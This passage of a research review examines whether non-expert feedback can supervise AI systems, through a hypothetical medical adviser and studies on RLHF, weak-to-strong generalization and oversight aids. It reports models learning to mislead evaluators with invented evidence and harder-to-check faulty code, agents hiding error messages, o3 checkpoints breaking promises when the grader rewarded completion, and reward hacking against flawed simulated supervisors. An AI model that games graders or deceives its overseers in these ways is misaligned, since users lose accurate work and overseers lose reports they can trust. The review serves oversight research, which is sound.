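Here g_d describes how the reward model's error on that comparison changes with the model's parameters, and g_expert describes the same for the expert comparisons. H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters. A positive influence means that giving the comparison more weight would make the reward model worse at predicting the experts' choices. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is not feasible for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximate it.

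In a test on real ratings of chatbot answers, human checkers reviewed the 100 comparisons that the method marked as most harmful. They found that the wrong answer had won in 47 of them, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. The checkers judged 38 of the marked comparisons to be correct, so the method is better suited to picking out ratings for review than to changing them automatically.

A second experiment is closer to the problem of non-expert supervision. It simulates an expert, Alice, who labels 432 pairs of answers, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218. Each prefers the answer with the higher weighted total of four scores (correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), but Bob uses the wrong weights. Min and colleagues trained a reward model on Bob's labels, found which labels most helped or harmed its predictions of Alice's choices, and used the pattern in those labels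 to correct Bob's weights.

Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the accuracy of the reward model trained on his labels rose by only 2.2%. Even 50 expert comparisons were enough to correct Bob's weights.

Bob is a very unusual non-expert, though, because he sees the same correctness score for each answer as Alice does and only gives it the wrong weight. An office worker who rates health advice often doesn't know whether it is accurate, and giving accuracy the right weight wouldn't supply that knowledge. Min and colleagues acknowledge that real experts and non-experts might score the same quality differently, and recommend experiments with people.

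For the health adviser, clinicians could label a few hundred pairs of answers, and the method could pick out the office workers' most harmful ratings for discussion. This would break the rule excluding experts, so the result would measure how much a little expert time can achieve. A fair test would also train a model on the clinicians' labels alone, since these might work just as well without the office workers' ratings.

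### The same model with different labels

Researchers could measure the effect of missing expertise more directly by having lay people and specialists label the same examples, training a copy of the same model on each set of labels, and comparing the results. This would isolate the effect of the labels, but it would leave out the repeated rounds of feedback and the decision to stop. Recent work in medicine and law uses similar designs but compares other sources of labels.

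*Taurus* (2026) trained models to outline structures in CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) with labels from five sources. It used the same training recipe for every source, with three runs each, and tested the models on held-out human labels. Models trained on labels from its basic AI-assisted system did much worse than those trained on human labels. Reviewing the AI-assisted labels before training helped a lot on one collection of scans. It made no difference on another, where 13 of the 78 training labels had the wrong orientation and the reviewing tools could not fix them. Repeating the experiment with labels from lay people in place of the AI-assisted ones would provide the missing comparison between non-expert and expert feedback.

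In law, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) had GPT-5.2 score answers to legal questions against authoritative reference answers, which produced about 39,000 comparison pairs for training a reward model. Neither lay people nor lawyers labeled the pairs.

Expertise probably matters more for some judgements than for others. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), three dermatologists checked a sample of the work medical crowd workers had done to clean up an image collection. The two groups agreed on 96% of the images when judging whether an image was off-topic or nearly identical to another, but on only 67% when judging whether it had the wrong label. *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* similarly suggests that crowd workers may do as well as experts when a feature is visible on the surface of a text, for example when a medical text states outright what caused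 a disease, and less well when they have to infer it. A reward model trained on lay ratings of health advice might therefore learn to recognise clear and polite answers almost as well as one trained on clinicians' ratings, but learn much less about which treatments are safe, a difference that averaging over both kinds of judgement would hide.

Non-expert labels may also improve current models less than they improved earlier ones. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and only the highest-quality labels can improve them further. Developers could give better raters more influence, as *REALM* (2026) does during fine-tuning by estimating each annotator's expertise instead of treating the majority's answer as correct. But this can't help much with a question that nearly all the annotators get wrong.

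#### Training without any raters

Even if a model trained by non-experts does well, the non-experts may not deserve the credit. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models on labels that the models produced themselves. Their method looks for a set of labels with two properties. Each label should be easy for the model to predict from all the others, and the labels should not contradict each other, so two different answers to a sum can't both be right. The method scores a set of labels as follows:

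score = α × (how well the labels predict one another) − (number of contradictions)

The number α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, fixes any contradictions, and usually keeps a change only if the score improves. Suppose the model has to label four statements: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the same two statements about writing correct code and cheating on its tests. Labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless is consistent and fits the model's concept of harmlessness. The opposite labels are just as consistent but fit that concept badly, so they score lower.

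Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on labels from different sources and measured how often the resulting models agreed with reference labels:

| Task | Reference labels | Crowd labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising true answers | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
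| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The third row includes real non-expert labels but no expert ones. Its test labels were majority votes of four human annotators, while the crowd labels used in training came from one annotator each. The model's advantage of 2.5 percentage points therefore shows that its own labels predicted the majority vote of non-experts slightly better than one annotator's labels did.

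The fourth task comes closer to sandwiching, because the model was better at it than people. Five annotators saw pairs of blog posts and could tell which post a man had written only 60% of the time. When Wen and colleagues put 48 pairs that these annotators had labelled into the model's prompt, the model did worse than it could with correct labels. Only 53.8% of the annotators' labels for these pairs were right, little better than guessing. The correct answers came from the bloggers' own descriptions of themselves, so the task needed no experts.

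Wen and colleagues then tried the method on a much larger scale at Anthropic. They trained one reward model on labels that Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained version had produced for itself and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products, then used each to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, so the ratings came from another Anthropic model rather than from human experts.

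These results suggest that the health adviser test should include another arm, where the model trains on its own labels. Suppose clinicians accept 40% of the starting model's answers, 58% after the office workers train it and 60% after it trains on its own labels. By the usual formula, the office workers would have recovered 60% of the gap from 40% to 70%. But the model could have done slightly better without them, so their feedback would have added nothing beyond what its own labels provide.

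Self-labelling only works when the model has already learned the right concept of the task. Wen and colleagues tested this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not have learned this preference beforehand, and its own labels produced results no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) similarly concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that such methods succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the process that produced the data.

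Medical knowledge may not meet this condition, because a widespread misconception can be just as consistent as the truth. If the model's labels match the misconception, the office workers may not catch it, because many of them will have heard the same bad advice. Their feedback is more likely to help with what the model can't work out from its training text, such as how much detail they want or which risks worry them most.

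## When does repeated feedback make a model more convincing rather than more correct?

Training a model on non-experts' ratings can raise its approval rate without making its answers right more often. Suppose half of the health adviser's answers are right. The office workers approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so they approve 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 60% of all answers. Developers then train the model on these verdicts. Afterwards, half of its answers are still right, but the office workers approve 85% of the right ones and 64% of the wrong ones, so overall approval rises to 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 74.5%.

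Repeated feedback can make a model more convincing rather than more correct because training strengthens any feature of an answer that tends to win approval. Some of these features are associated with good medical advice, but others, such as a confident tone, a precise statistic or the absence of stated doubt, also make non-experts more likely to approve wrong answers. If the model can learn these persuasive features more easily than it can correct its mistakes, training will mostly change how its answers sound.

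The next round then starts from worse ratings. Suppose the office workers compare a right answer with a wrong one, choose the one they approve of, and pick at random if they approve of both or neither. Before training, they would have chosen the right answer 70% of the time. Now they choose it only 60.5% of the time, and by the reward model's formula its lead in score shrinks from 0.85 to 0.43. They approve a polished wrong answer 64% of the time and a plain wrong one 40% of the time, so the polished one wins 62% of comparisons between them, which gives it a lead of 0.49. Polishing a wrong answer therefore now raises the score slightly more than correcting a polished one does, and more polish will widen the difference.

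The office workers' own dashboard reports progress throughout:

| Measure | Before | After | Can the office workers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers they approve | 60% | 74.5% | Yes |
| Agreement between two office workers judging independently | 60% | 64% | Yes |
| Answers that are right | 50% | 50% | No |
| Wrong answers they approve (false positive rate) | 40% | 64% | No |
| Approved answers that are right | 67% | 57% | No |

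If the office workers assume that their judgement is as good as before, they will misread these figures. With the old approval rates of 80% and 40%, the model would need to be right 86% of the time to reach 74.5% approval. The office workers would therefore have a seemingly good reason to stop training and declare it ready, but the clinicians would then find that it had not improved at all.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

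Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported a similar pattern with real people. They trained two small language models with RLHF and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. One model answered questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and could read the story. Ten students experienced in Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

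| Task and source of the training reward | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| QuALITY, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| APPS, two simple tests per program | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The headline figures of 24.1% for QuALITY and 18.3% for APPS are the percentage-point increases in the first and third rows. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the QuALITY model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the error easy for an evaluator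 to find.

The evaluators didn't train these models. For the first row, Wen and colleagues fitted a reward model to about 8,500 judgements that other people had made without a time limit in an earlier study. For the second, they used nearly 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors say which of two models' replies they prefer. The programming reward involved no human ratings, and a program earned it by passing the two easiest official tests for its problem, which imitated the simple tests that evaluators had written in a pilot study. Nobody supplied fresh ratings as the models changed, so the study covers one round of optimisation against a fixed reward, not the repeated feedback of an inner loop.

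In a further experiment, the team rewarded the models for being correct. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws caused much of the effect.

#### The re-examination

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) accepts that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but reports serious problems in the original experiment's code. The QuALITY reward models didn't receive the story, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of a story that was typically about 5,000 tokens long. By GPT-4o's assessment, this extract was too short to settle the answer in 86% to 89% of cases, so the model usually had to guess, and the reward model couldn't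 detect wrong guesses. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues repaired the set-up that used general chat preferences. They switched to a newer model that could take in the whole story, gave the reward model the story too, and had the newer model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to just over 70%, up from about 50% in the original experiment. Without the full story but with the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They report no reward hacking even in this version, but they define it as reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition would not cover the health adviser's problem, where accuracy stays level. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two set-ups.

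In a reply published with the critique, members of the original team say that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate judges who have no time to check a long article. They describe the experiment as a deliberately simplified model of flawed supervision and point out that they never rewarded or prompted deception directly. They also say that training software commonly cuts off long inputs. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a study of bad supervision. But the original paper describes its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and doesn't mention the missing text, so it misleads readers about how often ordinary training would have this effect.

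The critique changes what we can conclude about non-expert supervision, but the evaluators still accepted more wrong answers from these trained models. In the original QuALITY experiment, the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, whereas in the repaired version both could. Sandwiching concerns a third case, in which the model could give the right answer but its supervisors can't recognise it. The programming experiment comes closest to this case, since rewarding correctness did improve the programs, but the cut-off problem descriptions make that result less certain too.

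### When raters see only part of what happened

The same problem can arise with raters who reason sensibly from what they see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed feedback from a person who sees only part of an AI system's work and forms beliefs about the rest. Let G be the true value of what the system did and G_obs the value the rater would expect from the visible part. The rater can make two kinds of error:

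overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

Ordinary RLHF pushes the system towards the highest average G_obs, in other words towards work that looks best. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which the resulting behaviour can be worse than the truly best behaviour:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the average overestimation error is higher than under the truly best behaviour, and the work looks better to the rater.
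- **Overjustification:** the average underestimation error is lower, but the true value of the work is lower too.

They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best is not actually the best. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

Their examples involve an AI agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 and a failure with an error message is worth −4, so an ordinary attempt is worth 1 on average. The agent can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the user doesn't learn of the problem, so hiding errors is worth only 0.5 on average. But a rater who sees an empty log may think there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent never tried, which would be worth 0.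 The empty log then looks worth −1, and hiding errors looks worth (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5 on average. Training on this rater's feedback would teach the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation.

In the second example, a successful installation leaves no message. It is worth 6, but a rater who thinks it equally likely that the agent did nothing will value it at 3. The agent can print a long log to prove that it did the work, but this wastes the user's time and reduces the value by 2, to 4. The rater also values this version at 4, so training favours it over the better silent installation, a problem called overjustification.

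The two examples show why telling raters to be more suspicious isn't enough. In the first, a rater who put the chance of a hidden failure above 80% would stop rewarding the trick. But in the second, the rater's suspicion causes the waste. Office workers who trust the adviser too much may reward it for leaving out its doubts about a dose, while those who trust it too little may reward long explanations and lists of references that make the advice to call an ambulance hard to find.

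Lang and colleagues checked their theory in very simple environments with a simulated rater. The theory covers raters who lack information about what happened, whereas a lay supervisor may see the whole answer but lack the knowledge to judge it. The mathematics still applies if G_obs stands for the value a lay person would expect after reading the answer, but nobody has measured that value for health advice. The analysis also keeps the rater's beliefs fixed. Real supervisors could learn over several rounds that an empty log often means failure, but only if they found out what had happened.

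### Do supervisors notice that they are wrong?

Two studies in which people supervised fixed AI systems found that the supervisors' confidence was a poor guide to the quality of their judgement. Supervisors may therefore not notice when their judgement gets worse.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it visibly failed the automatic checks. In the other two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight:

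- **Perceived oversight** is how careful and successful people think they were, which the study measured with ratings from 1 to 5.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what they visibly did to check the work, such as running tests or rereading the requirements.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5. They went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40, and this produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. In one task, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not have exposed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should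 be zero.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect than their ratings of their confidence. Self-rated thoroughness averaged 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it, but this gap mostly reflected differences between tasks done by the same person, and the ratings were a poor way to compare people. Programming knowledge also mattered. Beginners fixed about 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

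The confirmation bias study by Recchia and colleagues tested people on subjects that most of them didn't know. In its first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. They gave a first guess, talked to a chatbot and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four, and told participants that it was usually but not always right. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by copying the chatbot's direct answers. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds people gave the chatbot's direct answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right, and still more than doubled them when it was wrong.

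More time and access to other sources did not solve the problem. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. About 74% of their final answers were right. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing an AI answer got 73% right. During the research, people who had seen the AI's answer became more confident in it even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group paid $15 for each correct answer. The researchers suggest that people treated support for any one of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion.

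These studies did not train a model on the participants' judgements. If developers did, keeping only the confident judgements would still leave many errors in the training data, as with the group votes in Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment.

### Models that track what a grader rewards

In the health adviser case, the model doesn't need to represent who is rating it, because training strengthens whatever wins approval. A model that does represent its grader could also change its behaviour when it gets new information about what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. The training run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

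The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, they reversed the two preferences. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish.

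| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late in training. The researchers found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law, though the rise was weak or uncertain in some evaluations. The versions differed much less in how they handled conflicts among those other three.

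Long training against a grader can therefore make a model's honesty depend on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. If the graders are office workers who prefer reassuring answers, the model might reassure them even when it could give a more accurate answer. If it detected signs of expert evaluation in the final comparison, it might also give clinicians more careful answers than it gives ordinary users, and the clinicians would then overestimate how well the training had worked.

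The results don't show that a model learns the blind spots of non-expert raters, because the grader in the documents was an automatic code scorer and no non-experts rated anything. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so the rates don't describe the o3 model that OpenAI released. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its starting rate, perhaps as a side effect of making honesty more prominent.

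### Which remedies help?

Asking for evidence works only if the supervisor can check it. The model that Wen and colleagues trained was good at inventing statistics and quoting selectively. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the evidence came from running the code, so the agent's explanations couldn't change it. Participants fixed 26 of the 35 defects for which they had produced evidence that revealed the problem, and 2 of the other 36. The evidence may not account for the whole difference, because better programmers may both run better tests and make better repairs.

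Help with finding evidence, by contrast, did not raise scores. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without the list. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The online research itself had made people more confident in the AI's wrong answers, but no more accurate than someone who copied the AI.

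**Critiques and opposing arguments** can make people defer less. In the first experiment, half of the participants read the chatbot's arguments for both options before talking to it. The conversation then multiplied the odds they gave to the chatbot's direct answer by about 3, compared with 5 for the other participants. Those who read the arguments were also more accurate when that answer was wrong, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, which was not a reliable improvement.

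Their probabilities were also less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329. When a chatbot is right three times out of four, people who defer to it strongly score well. The arguments might be more useful with the health adviser, which is right only half the time. Debate between two AI models did better in Carro and colleagues' experiment, but their comparison group talked to a consultant assigned to argue one side, whether or not it was true. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than seeing the answer a leading model prefers.

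All of these aids were tested on models that nobody had trained to get past them. If office workers use a critic model when they rate answers, training will favour answers in which neither they nor the critic finds errors. An aid that catches many errors in the first round may therefore catch fewer in the fifth. Wen and colleagues similarly complain that most research on helping evaluators hasn't tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors. In their own test, an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity was almost perfect at recognising bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained programming model.

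**Delayed outcomes** had the largest measured effect, which was on people's checking rather than their confidence. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their code had performed in fuller tests. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Participants didn't check more often, but they aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, and was still 3.94 on the defects they missed in the second round. No comparison group did the second round without seeing first-round results, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

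A visible failure may also make people more watchful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people. If the effect is real, a mostly reliable adviser would be hard to supervise, because each good answer would make the office workers less watchful for the next bad one.

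Outcomes would be slower and less clear in medicine than in programming. A rash may clear up after bad advice, and the harm from a drug combination may take months to appear. Office workers could use outcomes they observe themselves without breaking the expert exclusion rule, but using a clinician's explanation of what went wrong would break it.

Developers could also change how they interpret the ratings. Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm a correct description of what the simulated rater could see and believed. In four test cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings did not contain enough information to identify the right goal. The method also requires developers to know what raters believe about the part they can't see. Developers would need a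 detailed account of the office workers' medical misconceptions, which would be hard to write without a clinician.

Researchers who can't prevent the problem can still measure it, but the test answers have to come from the latest model. A fixed set of known wrong answers mixed into the office workers' batches would go out of date. In the health adviser case, the office workers would still reject 60% of the old wrong answers after training, because only the new ones have become more persuasive. After the inner loop ends, office workers and clinicians could independently judge 100 answers from the first model and 100 from the last. About 50 answers in each set would be wrong, enough to estimate the 24-point rise in the false positive rate to within about 19 points either way.

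## Can simulated supervisors stand in for non-expert people?

Tests with people are slow even when nobody trains a model. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of helping people judge claims about COVID-19. They screened 650 candidates to find 68 judges with suitable prior beliefs, then collected 896 usable sessions of about 11 minutes each, for a total of about 164 hours of judging.

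Repeated training multiplies the cost of human feedback. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowd workers about $3,000 to compare pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions. Testing three versions of a method, each with five groups of supervisors and four rounds of the inner loop, would take 60 such batches and cost about $180,000. At the prices *AlpacaFarm* reports, language models would make the same comparisons for about $3,600.

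### A weaker model in the non-expert's place

In 2022 Samuel Bowman, first author of that year's experiment with human participants, proposed "artificial sandwiching". A second language model plays the non-expert, and researchers choose or restrict it so that it can't do the task alone. For example, a small model might judge a debate between two larger ones about an exam question, or a model that can take in only a short text might question one that has read the whole document. Researchers could test a new version of a method in a few hours instead of several weeks.

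The main difficulty is that a small and a large version of the same assistant may have no conflicting aims. If they differ only in ability, the small model should ask the large one for the answer and copy it, and it would then score well without overseeing anything. Bowman therefore thought that researchers might have to create a conflict, for instance by telling the large model to mislead.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) uses a weaker model to judge stronger ones. In one setup, a strong model acts as a consultant and argues for an answer that the researchers picked at random, right or wrong. In another, two strong models debate. Judges did better on every task with debate than with a single consultant. But debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Results were mixed on the other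 tasks, including mathematics and coding.

How useful a method looks in such a test depends on how often the researchers make the assistant argue for the wrong answer. If a consultant is randomly assigned one of two answers to defend, judges who always believe it will score 50%, so almost any scepticism helps. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, the chatbot was right often enough that people would have scored slightly higher than they did by copying its answers.

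A commenter on Bowman's proposal suggested using chess to create the conflict deliberately. A weak player would get advice from a strong program that sometimes recommends a random move, or a move from a program trained to lose in ways that only experts notice. Bowman doubted that learning from noisy advice was specifically an alignment problem. The losing moves seem more relevant to alignment, because a weak player can't average them out as easily as random ones. Another commenter objected that debates about multiple-choice questions leave out the task of conveying a person's goals to the model. Zhou and colleagues' simulated users had goals to convey, but they could also see the target document.

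### Planted flaws in a word game

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) describes experiments with hundreds of training steps and no people. They use a simplified version of the party game Codenames:

1. A language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, sees six good words and four bad words and gives a clue.
2. A fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it reaches a bad word. The true score is the number of good words it guesses.
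3. A simulated supervisor rates the clue. It is a short computer program that can ask which of two words is more similar to the clue.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards clues that the supervisor rates highly, and the process repeats.

The researchers wrote one flawless simulated supervisor and three with flaws. The lazy supervisor ignores two of the good words, so it sometimes underrates a clue. The negligent one ignores two of the bad words, so it overrates clues that would lead to them. The biased one looks at every word but halves the similarity of two bad words, which has nearly the same effect as ignoring them.

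They compared three training methods. In the first, the supervisor estimates the score without aid. In consultancy, the model also lists the good words it is aiming at, and the supervisor only decides whether the guesser will pick all of them. In the critiques method, a second model learns to point out bad words that the guesser would pick before one of the targets, and the supervisor only judges whether any of these objections is valid.

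In some runs, the researchers also rewarded the model for clues that the flawed supervisor overrated. This gave the model a reason to cheat, making the test harder for a method that might have worked once by luck. Each cell below gives the average true score without this extra reward, then with it.

| Supervisor | Without aid | Consultancy | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3.29 / 3.29 | 3.11 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
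| Lazy | 3.06 / 2.71 | 3.11 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
| Negligent | 2.78 / 1.73 | 2.70 / 2.35 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
| Biased | 2.69 / 1.46 | 2.76 / 2.38 | 2.60 / 2.40 |

The unaided negligent supervisor greatly overestimated its model's average score, putting it at 4.22 when the true average was 2.78, and at 4.00 when the extra reward had lowered the true average to 1.73.

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* reports that its methods can "fully compensate" for a supervisor's flaws, meaning that the method removes the step in which the flaw occurs. Under consultancy, the supervisor never has to go through all the good words, so the lazy supervisor's habit of skipping two of them has no effect. The researchers checked this by starting the lazy and flawless runs with the same random numbers, and they stopped the duplicate run once its first steps proved identical. The matching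 scores in the table therefore come from a single run, and the paper acknowledges that the code completely determined this result.

The aided models also scored somewhat lower than the model trained by the flawless supervisor without aid, although they trained for twice as many steps. Without the extra reward for deception, the aids made little difference. Consultancy raised the final score with the lazy supervisor by 0.05, and critiques raised it with the negligent supervisor by 0.17. With the extra reward, critiques raised the final score with the negligent supervisor by 1.14.

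Neither method removes the biased supervisor's flaw, which lies in the final judgement itself. With the extra reward, its models still scored much higher under consultancy (2.38) than without aid (1.46). But a simple search that drew eight random clues and kept one with the highest reward scored 1.13 under consultancy and 1.16 without aid. The weakness was therefore still there, but the language model had not exploited it as fully as the search did.

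This problem is easier than supervising with people because the researchers knew each flaw before they chose a fix, and the flaw never changed. With the health adviser, a critic model that mentions drug interactions would help an office worker who forgot about them, but not one who firmly believes that herbal remedies can't interact with medicines and would reject the valid criticism. Researchers don't have a list of such beliefs, which may also change as the office workers talk to the model.

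### Weak-to-strong generalization

In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used small language models as simulated supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a strong model on these imperfect labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones. Pretraining the largest model took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

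The strong models nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. With the smallest supervisor, it recovered about 25%, but an extra training term raised this to nearly 80%. The term rewarded the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, the strong models recovered from near zero with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size.

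The task most like training the health adviser gave the worst results. When the strong model had to learn which chatbot replies people prefer, as a reward model does, it recovered only about 10% of the gap. Two changes together raised this to 30–40%, but one of them again used the correct labels to choose when to stop training.

The supervisors in these experiments also knew more than the name suggests, because they had learned the task from correct labels. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with 12 pairs of smaller models on 15 of the language tasks. On average, the "weak" supervisor was more accurate than the strong model at the start, at 79.2% compared with 75.1%. Training on the supervisor's labels raised the strong model's accuracy to 82.5%, while training on correct labels raised it to 86.3%. In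 an equivalent test of the health adviser, the office workers would first take a short medical course, which the expert exclusion rule forbids.

Some of the improvement came from what the supervisor knew. When the supervisor got a question right and the model trained on correct labels got it wrong, the model trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that training on correct labels does not set a true upper limit on performance, since a student model could combine its own knowledge with its supervisor's.

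#### One pass over fixed labels

The supervisor in weak-to-strong training labels a fixed set of examples once. It does not examine what the strong model has learned, query that model or determine whether it needs another round of training. Burns and colleagues therefore treat their approach as complementary to scalable oversight, in which the supervisor interacts with the strong model to give better feedback.

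Fixed labels may make the task harder, because a supervisor that has finished labelling can't respond to the model's mistakes. Office workers who inspect the adviser after each round might notice that it recommends antibiotics for colds and correct this in the next round. But fixed labels may also make the task easier, because the strong model can't influence them. If people rate the adviser's own answers, it can learn to write wrong answers that they approve. Burns and colleagues left for future work the question of whether their trained reward models would remain reliable when another model optimises against them.

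Interaction does not always help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges were exactly as accurate when they could question the debaters as when they only read the debate.

#### Later work

Much of the later research tries to keep the strong model from learning its supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from a mathematical analysis that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, and that training must not go on too long. Researchers could also discard labels that look wrong, but *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that this can leave a poorer set of questions, which makes the strong model do badly on hard ones. Its two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and in mathematics it recovered up to 100% of the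 performance gap for some models.

Such results may not carry over to unfamiliar questions. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a strong model can end up worse than its weak supervisor when the data differ from what the supervisor was trained on. For example, a model trained on office workers' ratings of its advice about common health complaints might handle rare emergencies worse than the workers would.

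Some remedies also rely on the supervisor not remembering its earlier answers. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) describes asking the weak model the same question several times and trusting consistent answers more. A person asked the same question five times in a row will remember the first answer, so their consistency is weaker evidence of reliability. The paper acknowledges that the subjectivity and variability of human labels could cause problems its methods don't fully address.

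Training can recover a high share of the gap even when the supervisor contributes little. In the 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, AI agents searched for better training methods. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right. As Anthropic describes it, the agent then skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On coding tasks, an agent ran the programs to see which worked.

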